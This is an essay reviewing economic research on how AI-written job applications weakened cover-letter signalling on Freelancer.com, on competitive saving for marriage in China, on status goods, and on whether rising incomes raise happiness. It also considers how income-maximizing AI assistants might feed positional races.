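On Freelancer.com, employers post short tasks such as building a website, and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief cover letter. In April 2023 the company gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for the job they were viewing. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September of that year. They measured how well each letter was tailored to the job by counting the words it shared with the job description and giving unusual words more weight. Using the tool made a letter much more tailored, by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most, so the tool narrowed the differences that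 employers had relied on.

A callback on the site is a private chat that the employer starts. Before the launch, workers who would get access to the tool received one for 7.37 percent of their applications, and Cui and colleagues estimate that access raised this rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2 percent. The estimate compares changes among these workers with changes among workers on cheaper plans. The two groups were very different before the launch, when the first sent about 19 applications per active week and the second sent two. The result does not hold under a standard check for whether the groups might have diverged even without the tool, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

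Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much the workers gained as a group. About 85 percent of applications came from workers with access to the tool. If employers made the same number of callbacks as before, a gap of 0.38 points would be a 0.06-point gain for workers with the tool plus a 0.32-point loss for those without it. Cui and colleagues argue that the wider effects on competition were probably similar for both groups. In that case, the estimate measures the tool's effect on one worker when the rest of the market stays as it is, which again concerns that worker's options rather than everyone's.

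The effect on employers is clearer. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback became 52 percent weaker, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Experienced employers discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones did. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it. So workers who wrote their own letters got less credit for the work, because employers couldn't be sure who had done it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, so the loss to people who used no AI could be smaller or larger than 36 percent.

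This part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch, so it can't separate the effect of the website's tool from that of other AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier and the more capable GPT-4 one month earlier. But the change began in the first month after the launch and lasted through September.

Employers turned to workers' records instead. Each worker has a reputation score that summarizes past jobs and reviews on the site, and the link between this score and the chance of a callback became 22 percent stronger. The share of jobs that led to a hire didn't change noticeably, nor did the share that workers completed or the prices they charged. This is somewhat reassuring about the market as a whole, but the study followed it for only five months after the launch. Applicants elsewhere may not have a similar record, since a student applying to college,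 for example, has no reviews from previous colleges.

In Spence's model, employers can respond by requiring more education when it becomes easier to get. Here they gave the signal less weight instead, and workers put less time into it. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button. Still, three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of winning the job, compared with an average chance of 0.44 percent. Differences in general ability don't explain this result, because the comparison is between letters by the same worker. But workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

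### Who gets hired when letters mean nothing?

Total hiring can stay the same while the people who get hired change. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on the same website, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade the application letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and they lowered the scores of letters that workers had copied from their own earlier applications.

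Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by about $26. Employers had good reason to care about letters, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote better ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a better letter no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among letters written with the website's tool, those that took longer got lower grades.

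This agrees with what Cui and colleagues found using a much simpler measure of tailoring, so the result probably doesn't depend on how one grades a letter. However, both studies use data from one website, where most jobs are short and employers can easily see workers' reviews from past jobs.

To estimate who would lose work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a letter, and a good letter takes less effort for more able workers. Employers see the price, the worker's record and the letter, whose quality depends partly on luck. Galdin and Silbert worked backwards from workers' actual choices to the abilities and costs that would make those choices sensible. Then they removed the letters from the model and let workers and employers adjust.

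In this simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The change also depends on how much it costs a worker to do the job, which limits how low a price that worker can accept:

| Simulated change in the chance of being hired | Lowest fifth of costs | Highest fifth of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −15% | −24% |
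| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most, because good letters had justified their high prices. The 39 percent gain for the least able workers with high costs is small in absolute terms, since employers rarely hire them in either case. Employers can't easily identify able workers in other ways, because a worker's record, country and time of arrival explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Without letters, applicants compete more on price, which puts abler workers at a disadvantage because they tend to have somewhat higher costs.

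The overall losses are small. Workers' surplus, meaning their pay minus the cost of applying and doing the work, falls by 4 percent. Employers hire less able people but pay about 5 percent less, so they end up less than 1 percent better off. Total surplus falls by 1 percent. These figures already count the time workers save by not writing letters. In Spence's simplest example, losing the signal saves workers everything they spent on it and does no harm on average. Here the saving is much smaller, because the average application took only a minute and a half, and employers lose information that had helped them choose.

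Employers hired the ablest workers 19 percent less often in a simulation, which doesn't show that they did so in 2024. The simulation assumes that letters become useless, whereas real employers still valued them more than half as much as before. It also leaves out anything else AI might change, such as how well a weak programmer can do the job. Finally, the model estimates ability partly from the effort workers put into their letters, so it overstates the ability of anyone who writes careful letters because they have more free time.

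The results from the website are hard to compare with those from the simulation. The average winning price fell from about $113 to $108 after ChatGPT came out, close to the 5 percent fall in the simulation. But the number of applicants per job also doubled, which could lower prices on its own. The share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1 percent. If employers were hiring much less able workers, we might expect a larger drop, unless AI made up for the workers' weaknesses.

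### More applications, less time on each

So far, AI seems to have reduced effort, which is the opposite of an arms race. Each application took less time after ChatGPT, but workers sent far more of them. The third row of this table multiplies the first two, and the other figures come from Galdin and Silbert:

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
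| Average minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Minutes that all applicants spent per job | about 43 | about 68 |
| Applications per job that the employer considered | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Share of applications from workers with no previous job on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| An application's chance of winning, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |

Applicants as a group spent roughly 60 percent more time applying for each job, although each application took about a quarter less time. The total is approximate because about 30 percent of applications have no usable record of time, and the later average covers only March to July 2024. The increase may also have causes other than AI, such as layoffs or growth in the site's membership.

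Individual workers don't seem to have tried harder. They sent 12.8 applications each in the later period, up from 10.4, but the time they spent on all of them fell slightly, from about 15 minutes to 14. The total grew because more people applied, about 134,000 compared with 92,000, even though the later period was three months shorter. In the contest model, when effort gets easier, people who had stayed out also enter, and the competition becomes more open and more wasteful. The rising share of newcomers fits this.

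The waste is much smaller than in the model contest with ten applicants, though, where the applicants used up 90 percent of the prize. If an hour of a worker's time is worth $10, a figure chosen only for illustration, all the applicants together spent about $11 of time on a job that paid about $108. This comparison understates the waste, because the $11 leaves out time spent looking for jobs, and the real prize is less than $108 since the winner still has to do the work. Even so, a few minutes of typing takes far less from applicants than years of extra schooling.

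Cui and colleagues, by contrast, didn't see a large increase in applications after the website launched its tool. They suggest this may be because the site limits free members to six applications a month and paying members to 50 or 100, depending on the plan. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cui and colleagues' data run from January to September 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. Galdin and Silbert compare a longer period with the years before ChatGPT, so they would pick up increases that came earlier or later. But limits of this size didn't stop applications per job from doubling.

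Applications on LinkedIn also rose 45 percent in a year, according to a June 2025 *New York Times* article cited by Cui and colleagues. Many people blame generative AI, but a weaker job market would also lead people to apply more, and the figure doesn't separate the two causes.

Software that applies for jobs on a worker's behalf existed before ChatGPT. Many applications on Freelancer.com have no record of the worker opening the job page before applying. Galdin and Silbert think these workers probably used programs that read job postings directly from the site. The share of such applications fell from about 40 percent before ChatGPT to 24 percent afterwards, so the doubling doesn't seem to have come from more of this kind of automation. The data end in July 2024, so we can't learn much from them about today's AI agents, which could find a job, write the letter and send it without the worker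 clicking on anything.

Employers on the site received 34 more applications per job but, judging by their clicks, considered only about five more. Most of the additional effort therefore went into applications that probably nobody read. Employers also gave more weight to workers' records, as they did in Cui and colleagues' data. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to an applicant as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and about $46 in 2024.

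Cui and colleagues worry that this favors established workers over newcomers, who can't build a record without being hired. But workers with no previous job on the site sent 8 percent of the applications that employers considered before ChatGPT and 15 percent afterwards. Their share of all applications rose slightly more slowly. These figures don't show how often newcomers got hired.

A record is harder to fake than a letter, but workers can still compete to build one, for instance by taking their first few jobs at a loss. If many do, their reviews will set them apart less. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could invest in tests that AI can't game, or hire people for short trials and judge them by their work. Trials would help newcomers get started. But the employer who tries out an unknown worker pays for what later employers can learn free from the reviews, so employers may offer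 too few trials.

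## Are savings and status goods caught in the same race?

People keep competing after they find work because some of the things wages buy are scarce. More money nearly always gives a person more options, and some of those options don't depend on how much money other people have. Estimates of how much of this benefit is competitive have mostly been guesswork, except in China, where economists have tried to measure how much parents save to outdo other parents.

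### Saving for a son's wedding

Chinese households saved 16 percent of their disposable income in 1990 and 30 percent in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011) proposed in *The Competitive Saving Motive* that a shortage of women caused much of the rise. Without sex selection, about 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. By 2005, after two decades of strict birth quotas and sex-selective abortions, China had more than 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, and about 30 million more males than females aged 25 or under.

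By custom, the groom's family provides a home for the couple, or most of the money for one, and pays for most of the wedding. In 26 villages in Guizhou province, the median wedding cost the groom's family more than eight times the local yearly income per person. These families saved as much as half their income in the year before the wedding.

When women are scarce, a son from a richer family has a better chance of marrying, so parents of sons have a reason to save more. But if a town has 114 young men and 100 young women, at least 14 of the men will stay single however much their parents save. Wei and Zhang call the extra saving "futile" for the country as a whole.

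Simply comparing parents of sons with parents of daughters wouldn't prove this, because parents without a son may need to save more for their own old age. Wei and Zhang therefore used a 2002 survey of families in 122 rural counties and 70 cities to test whether parents of sons saved more where women were scarcer. In the countryside they did. The estimates imply that when the number of young men per 100 young women rises from 105 to 114, one-child families with a son save about 12 percentage points more of their income. Families with a daughter showed no clear change.

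The contrast between families with sons and families with daughters is the best evidence in the study. If people in some counties were just more anxious about the future, parents of daughters there should have saved more as well. It is also unlikely that keen savers chose to have boys, since these families had only one child and few Chinese parents aborted a first pregnancy because of the child's sex.

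The size of the effect is much less certain. The sample included only 580 rural families with a son, and the central estimate is 12 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 3 to 21. That estimate is larger than the entire rise in the average rural saving rate.

In cities, parents of daughters saved more too. Wei and Zhang suggest that families with sons bid up the price of housing, so everyone had to save more to buy a home. Ten more young men per 100 young women was associated with 7.4 percent higher urban housing costs. About half of the difference came from larger homes and half from a higher price per square metre. Their explanation is plausible, but the urban results lack the contrast that made the rural ones convincing, so some other difference between cities could have led both kinds of family to save more.

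### How much of the rise did competition cause?

To estimate the effect on the whole country, Wei and Zhang compared provinces between 1980 and 2007. Because errors in their sex-ratio figures would make the effect look too small, they also used an instrument, something that shifts the sex ratio but shouldn't affect saving in any other way. Provinces set different fines for having too many children, and higher fines led to more sex-selective abortions. Wei and Zhang used the fines from 14 years earlier to predict how scarce women would be when those children grew up, then tested whether families saved more where predicted scarcity was greater. In one version, they also used the share of each province's population that belonged to ethnic minorities exempt from the birth quotas.

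Between 1990 and 2007, the average saving rate across provinces rose by 16 percentage points. The last two rows of this table give Wei and Zhang's own results, and the first two apply the same arithmetic to other estimates in their paper:

| Method | Extra saving from the scarcity of women | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing provinces, no instrument | 2.5 points | 16% |
| Fines and the exempt share of the population | 5.5 points | 34% |
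| Two kinds of fine (their preferred version) | 9.7 points | about 60% |
| One kind of fine | 10.5 points | 66% |

The preferred estimate is almost four times the simple one. Errors in the data could explain that, but so could a flaw in the instrument. Fines also discourage parents from having more children, and parents with fewer children have more money to save and can expect less support in old age. *China's High Savings* (Zhang, Brooks and colleagues, 2018), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, cites a finding by Choukhmane and colleagues that Chinese families with twins save about 10 percentage points less than families with one child. If higher fines raised saving by making families smaller, Wei and Zhang's estimate of the effect of scarce brides would include some of that increase. Their regressions control for the age mix of each province, which partly addresses the problem.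 Wei and Zhang also tested statistically whether the two kinds of fine give consistent answers, but that test can't detect a flaw that both fines share.

The Fund's economists estimate that demographic change, chiefly smaller families, can explain about half of the rise in household saving without any competition for brides. They also give a large role to the loss of secure jobs, pensions and health cover during the 1990s, and mention the sex ratio only in a footnote. Half plus 60 percent is more than the whole rise, even before counting those losses. The studies use different methods and periods, so the shares need not add up to 100, but they can't all be right as they stand.

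A later criticism is that men can respond to a shortage of women by marrying later. Nie (2020), in *Marriage Squeeze, Marriage Age and the Household Savings Rate in China*, built a model in which a man's appeal depends on his wealth and age. Allowing men to wait reduced the response of saving to the shortage by 45 percent. Wei and Zhang's figure doesn't need the same reduction, because their data already include the effect of Chinese men postponing marriage. Nie's result counts more against theoretical models that produce a large effect by assuming everyone marries at the same age.

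Later evidence has weakened the case for the larger estimates. Wei and Zhang expected competitive saving to become more important, since the generations with the most unbalanced sex ratios had yet to reach marriageable age. But the household saving rate levelled off around 2012 and then began to fall. This doesn't refute the estimates, because better pensions and health insurance may have hidden a growing marriage effect.

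Evidence from elsewhere suggests that marriage customs matter. *The Impact of Pre-marital Sex Ratios on Household Saving* uses national figures from 1975 to 2010 and finds that a surplus of men was associated with more saving in Korea and less in India, where the bride's family pays a large dowry. We would expect this if families save for marriage and scarce brides can marry on better terms. However, 36 years of national averages per country leave many other explanations possible.

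Competition for brides probably did raise saving in China. The main evidence is the rural comparison, which is hard to explain any other way. Its share of the increase in saving seems more likely to be well below 60 percent than near it.

### What savings do whatever the neighbours have

Even in rural China, most saving had other purposes. When families in the 2002 survey named their two most important reasons for saving, 52 percent named children's education, 47 percent retirement, 33 percent a child's wedding, 19 percent medical bills and 18 percent building a house. Saving for retirement or medical bills isn't competitive, but saving for education partly is, as the Korean tutoring figures suggest. Saving for a house may be too, since Wei and Zhang found in interviews that parents often considered one essential for a son's marriage.

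People save less for emergencies when someone else covers the risk. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings*, found that a 10 percent increase in local government spending on health care was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in rural saving rates over the medium term. City households without official urban residency, which have less access to public benefits, saved 6.8 percentage points more of their income than similar households with it, probably as a buffer against emergencies.

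Savings can even be more useful when others have them too. Someone with six months of living costs in the bank can turn down a job with unpaid overtime. If only one applicant can do this, the employer hires somebody else, but if most can, the employer may have to drop the unpaid overtime. This is the opposite of Cohen's locked room, where once one person leaves, the rest can't.

Savings also pay for investment. A family that buys a delivery van can carry goods whether or not the family next door owns one, although each family will get fewer customers if the whole street buys vans. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that households across China saved so much that the investment their savings paid for could bring lower and lower returns.

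Competitive saving is also less wasteful than effort in the ten-person contest, where losers recovered nothing. A family whose son never marries still owns the house and the money. If he does marry, his wife shares them. For this reason, Wei and Zhang accept that extra saving isn't necessarily bad for society, although men would be better off if they could all agree to save less. Families still lose whatever they went without while saving, which may be a great deal for people who save half of a low income.

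An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have good reason to build a savings buffer for its user. But a buffer has a natural limit, because a second year of living costs adds much less security than the first month. The sum needed to win a house or a bride has no such limit, since it depends on what rivals have saved. If every user's assistant tries to stay ahead, that sum keeps rising as they all save more.

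Chinese house prices began to fall in 2021, and Xu and colleagues found that people with no home and little money in the bank have since stopped saving extra for a down payment. They suggest that these people lost confidence and put off buying.

### Keeping up by spending

Rivalry can also make people save too little. Robert Frank, who named the positional externality, describes an "expenditure cascade." When the richest people build larger houses, those just below them start to see larger houses as normal and build them too. This influences the people below them in turn, all the way down to families whose income hasn't grown.

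*Trickle-Down Consumption*, by Bertrand and Morse, compared changes in top incomes across US states. Where the rich got richer, everyone else spent a larger share of their own income. An earlier version, *Trickledown Consumption*, estimated that middle-income households would have saved 2.6 to 3.2 percent more in the mid-2000s if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median.

People might spend more because they expect to become rich themselves, or because rich neighbours push up local prices. Bertrand and Morse tested both and concluded that neither could be the whole explanation. They also found that households shifted their budgets towards goods that other people can see, which fits a concern with status. But their results could also be explained by better shops and restaurants opening where many rich people live, which gives everyone else more to spend money on.

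A Dutch lottery comes closer to a clean test. Each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to residents who bought a ticket. A postcode has about 19 households. About a third of them win, and their prize is worth about eight months' income on average. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found that non-players who lived next door to a winner spent significantly more on cars than other non-players did. In a 2008 version, they also found an effect on exterior home renovations.

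Chance picks the postcode and the neighbours' own incomes don't change, so the winners' luck very likely caused the neighbours' extra spending. The reason is less certain. Neighbours may have wanted to keep up, but a new car next door could also remind them that theirs is getting old, or a winner might sell them an old car. The effects appeared in cars and house fronts, which matters because everyone on the street can see them.

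An assistant that favours accumulation would therefore intensify one race and weaken another. If it talked its user out of a new car, the neighbours would have one less car to match, and everyone on the street might find it easier to save. But they could later use their savings to bid for the same few houses. The effect on the street depends on what people eventually do with the money and on how the assistant measures options. An assistant that pursued social status for its user, as Cannell suggested, might approve of an impressive car if it helped its owner meet useful people.

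### Would people rather be rich or richer?

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds, one where they had more than others and one where they had twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health took the survey, and 48 percent chose the higher rank over the higher income.

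More respondents chose higher rank over higher income when the amounts were larger. Only 33 percent preferred earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. When all the sums were four times larger, 48 percent preferred earning $200,000 while others earn $100,000 to earning $400,000 while others earn $800,000. Perhaps people care more about rank once they can afford what they need, though two questions aren't much evidence.

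Survey answers about rank also vary with the good. Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about rank in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such surveys, quotes similar results. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that a random sample of Swedes cared strongly about rank in income and cars, but much less in leisure and car safety. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found that people cared more about rank in houses and cars than in vacations and insurance, although their concern was considerable even for vacations and insurance.

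This ordering is a problem for assistants that undercount effort. If every assistant advises its user to trade free evenings for a higher salary, the users all give up something they value mostly for itself to get something they value partly by comparison with what others have.

Hypothetical choices are weak evidence, however. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on survey design, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Migration supports this, since millions of people want to move from poor countries to rich ones, where they often gain income but lose rank. But most everyday choices can't settle the matter, because a pay rise increases a person's income and rank together. Even when a survey asks respondents to assume that prices stay the same, they may also prefer rank because they know that richer neighbours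 can outbid them for a house.

In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues observed real purchases by working with an Indonesian bank that sells platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain-looking card with the same benefits. More people wanted the platinum card, and its owners were more likely to use it where others could see it. The difference in demand can't come from the card's services, so customers were probably paying for the impression it makes.

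A second experiment found evidence that such cards create positional externalities. In a third, the researchers raised people's self-esteem, which seemed to make them less interested in status goods. Bursztyn and colleagues presented this result as a firm causal effect in an earlier working paper, but described the evidence as only suggestive in the published version. If the effect is real, people's desire for status isn't fixed and depends partly on how they feel about themselves.

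The participants were well-off customers of one bank, and a credit card is a small purchase, but the experiment isolates something that the other studies can't. It also shows how much an assistant's recommendation would depend on its model of the world. An assistant that counted only what a card lets its user buy would rate the two cards equally, while one that had learned how waiters and business partners treat the owner of a platinum card would keep recommending it until everyone had one.

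### Can everyone climb a different ladder?

A common objection is that people can gain status in many ways. Someone with an ordinary job and an old car can be the best chess player in town, the organizer of a choir or the person everyone asks about roses. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people judge themselves by comparison, but suffer less from it if they don't all compare the same things. If a hundred people compete in a single ranking, only one can be first, but if they sort themselves into twenty clubs of five, twenty people can be first at something.

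This is a good objection when it comes to esteem. Clubs are easy to start, and people can leave groups where they rank low. An assistant that knew its user well could help them find a group that suited them, without anyone having to lose status.

Seeking status in a different field helps less when people want something in fixed supply. A local chess champion still needs money to buy a house near a good school. Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that many positional externalities cause large material costs as well as bad feelings, and that the people who bear them can't easily avoid them. Parents who don't care about status still lose the house, and perhaps the place at the school, if other families bid more.

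Different tastes help a little even here. If some families want to live by the park and others by the station, fewer of them bid for the same house. If women look for different qualities in a husband, more couples will suit each other, and parents have less reason to put everything into a bigger house. But different tastes don't add homes or brides, so in the town with 114 young men and 100 young women, at least 14 men stay single even if every man excels at something different.

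Empowerment-maximizing assistants would also tend to steer people back into crowded competitions, because they favour whatever is useful for the widest range of goals. A chess club title is valuable to someone who loves chess, but money, a good address and a well-known degree are useful to almost anyone, so everybody else's assistant would be competing for them too.

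## Does having more make people better off when everyone has more?

If the assistants succeed and all their users end up with more money, two theories predict that the users would be no happier. According to adaptation theory, people get used to what they have, so the pleasure of a pay rise fades even if nobody else gets one. Social comparison theory holds that people judge their income against other people's, so a pay rise raises their happiness less if everyone else gets one too.

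Only comparison creates a positional race. Someone who stops noticing their new kitchen after a year doesn't make the family next door worse off, but the kitchen does if it makes that family ashamed of their own. This adaptation still matters because it limits what anyone gains from accumulating things. It can also produce the flat happiness averages that people often take as proof of a race.

A simple formula keeps the two apart:

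happiness = a × log(own income) − g × log(own past income) − b × log(others' income)

Here *a* is the immediate benefit of income, *g* is how much of that benefit people lose as they get used to the income, and *b* is how much other people's income takes away. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of income counts equally. If only one person gets a permanent raise, their gain is proportional to *a* at first and to *a − g* in the long run. If everyone gets the same raise, each person's long-run gain is proportional to *a − g − b*.

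If average happiness stays flat while incomes grow, then *a − g − b* must be about zero. That could happen because people adapt completely, because they care only about relative income, or because of some mixture of the two. To learn anything about a race, we need separate evidence on *b*.

### Getting used to it

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge new experiences against what they are used to, so better circumstances soon feel ordinary. This effect is called the hedonic treadmill. The first well-known test came in 1978, when Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Participants rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.00 for the winners, 3.82 for the people who hadn't won and 2.96 for the accident victims.

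The study was far too small to show that winning the lottery doesn't make people happier, though it is famous for that finding. If people's answers typically vary by about a point, chance alone could shift the gap between two groups of 22 by 0.6 points either way. The results therefore fit anything from a moderate loss to a large gain in happiness for the winners.

People also wrongly cite the study by Brickman and colleagues as evidence that accident victims recover their happiness completely. Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that the study found the victims significantly less happy than the comparison group, though less unhappy than one might have expected.

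Larger studies that followed the same people for years found that adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of German surveys and found that people's life satisfaction fell when they lost their jobs and didn't fully recover even after they found new ones. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British data that people who became disabled regained only about 30 to 50 percent of their lost well-being, depending on the disability's severity. A textbook chapter by Replication Index (2026) notes that adaptation theory can't explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who are still content after 50 years together.

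Money can have lasting effects too. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a survey of Swedish lottery players, taken 5 to 22 years after a draw. It asked about happiness and life satisfaction in separate questions, according to SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a news item from Stockholm University's institute for social research. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

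This is much better evidence than the 1978 study, because it is far larger and winning is random. It suggests that *g* is smaller than *a*, at least for life satisfaction. But lottery winners become richer relative to other people as well as richer than before, so we can't learn from the study what would have happened if everyone in Sweden had won.

Losing a job seems to reduce life satisfaction by more than the lost income alone would explain. Prati and Senik analyzed 27,485 year-to-year changes among West Germans in the 1980s. Their estimates imply that doubling a household's income raised life satisfaction by about 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while becoming unemployed lowered it by 0.84 points, about five times as much, after accounting for the change in income. So if assistants compete for a fixed number of jobs, each user has a strong reason to want their own assistant to win,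 and losing may have a lasting effect on those who miss out.

### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

To measure the effect of comparison, researchers need other people's incomes to change while a person's own stays the same. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used two waves of interviews, conducted between 1987 and 1994, with 8,944 Americans living as couples. They rated their lives from 1 ("very unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"). Luttmer matched their answers to average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 people each.

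When two people had the same income, the one with richer neighbours tended to be less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness by about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. If we take this literally, *b* cancels almost all the lasting benefit of income, and a raise for everybody in the area would make nobody better off.

The true share may be smaller. People often misreport their income, which makes it look less important for their happiness than it is. Richer neighbours also push up the price of housing, so part of the loss could come from lower purchasing power, though that part would still be positional. But the share could also be larger, because richer neighbours can bring better schools and safer streets, which would hide some of the harm from comparison.

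Because the survey interviewed the same people twice, Luttmer could check whether a tendency for unhappy people to move to rich areas explained the result, and concluded that it didn't. Luttmer considers comparison the most likely cause, but calls the evidence for this only suggestive.

An experiment at the University of California avoids most of these problems. Card, Mas and colleagues (*Inequality at Work*, 2012) told randomly selected employees about a new website that listed what everyone at the university earned. They then surveyed all employees about their pay, their jobs and whether they planned to look for another one. Nobody's salary or rent changed, so any difference between the groups came from the information.

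Employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs when they learned about the website, and they were significantly more likely to say they would look for a new job. Those above the median were no more satisfied than before, so average satisfaction fell. Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank mattered more than how far their pay was from other people's.

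This study is the clearest evidence that comparisons can make people less satisfied, but envy isn't the only explanation. An employee who learns that colleagues earn more may conclude that the university has treated them unfairly, or that they could earn more elsewhere. The study also measured reactions soon after people got the information, so some of the dissatisfaction may have faded later.

Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, and many people looked up their neighbours and friends. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people then grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

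Making incomes easier to see widened the happiness gap by 29 percent, so it accounted for about 22 percent of the new gap. Perez-Truglia found suggestive evidence that some of this increase, though probably not all, came from people changing their minds about how their income compared with other people's. People may also have treated their richer acquaintances better once they knew who was richer.

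The wider gap could have left the average unchanged, if richer people gained as much as poorer people lost, whereas in California the average fell. Both studies measured the effect of learning about rank, but people already compared themselves with others before they had the websites. So neither study measures the full size of *b*, but both make it hard to believe that *b* is zero.

Comparison may matter more for some feelings than for others. *Income and Well-Being*, based on surveys in China, found that people with higher incomes were happier and more satisfied with their lives, and had fewer negative emotions. People in richer counties also had fewer negative emotions, but they weren't significantly happier or more satisfied. One reading is that money relieves hunger and cold regardless of what the neighbours have, but makes people happy only when they have more than others. However, counties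 differ in many other ways, and failing to find an effect of county income doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Richer people are happier, but that doesn't settle it

Surveys nearly always find that people with higher incomes are happier, but this isn't evidence either way about whether raising everyone's income would make everyone happier.

Imagine three people who earn 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 and rate their happiness at 5, 6 and 7. On one theory, happiness depends only on a person's own income, and each doubling adds one point. On the other, it depends only on how a person's income compares with the middle one. Both theories explain today's answers perfectly, but they disagree about what happens when all three incomes double:

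| | Lowest earner | Middle earner | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness today, on either theory | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After all incomes double, if only own income matters | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After all incomes double, if only relative income matters | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Surveying people only once can't distinguish between the last two rows, however many people take part. It also can't rule out that cheerful people find it easier to earn money, or that something else, such as good health, makes people both richer and happier.

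The best-known recent dispute about money and happiness concerns this kind of evidence. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Killingsworth's data came from 33,391 employed adults who reported on their phones how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks.

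The two sides then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found that average happiness rises with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, it levels off at about $100,000, while among the happiest 30 percent it rises faster above that point than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continued rise because their survey asked yes-or-no questions, and most well-off people already gave the happiest possible answers.

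Even the levelling off is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues assumed the threshold instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed a jump in happiness there. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, the evidence for a plateau was weak, and any flattening seemed to start only above $200,000, where the data included few people.

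For a positional race, it matters more that people with higher incomes reported feeling happier across almost the whole income range. An assistant could cite such data to justify continuing to raise its user's income. But Killingsworth and colleagues say they are describing associations between people, so we can't tell whether higher earners benefit from their money or from having more of it than others.

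The association is also weak. People with household incomes of $250,000 scored only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people with $15,000, or just over one point for each doubling of income. In the earlier study by Kahneman and Deaton, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

### Do countries get happier as they get richer?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin studied whether people become happier as their whole country gets richer, originally using data on trends in the United States alone. O'Connor's memoir *Richard A. Easterlin* (2026) summarizes his finding that richer countries tend to be happier at any given time, but that long-run growth doesn't bring a matching rise in happiness. The economist Moses Abramovitz named this the Easterlin paradox in 1979.

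Easterlin's explanation combined adaptation, in which people's aspirations rise with their own income, and comparison, in which they judge themselves against others. In his account, these effects cancel the benefit when all incomes rise together. But a flat trend in happiness alone can't separate adaptation from comparison.

People in richer countries are happier on average, which is a problem for the view that only comparison matters. If people cared only about how their income compared with their compatriots', the average Dane should be no happier than the average Bangladeshi. Perhaps people also compare themselves with foreigners, or perhaps richer countries are happier because they have better health care and less corrupt governments. But the simplest explanation is that some of the benefit of living in a rich country doesn't depend on being richer than one's neighbours.

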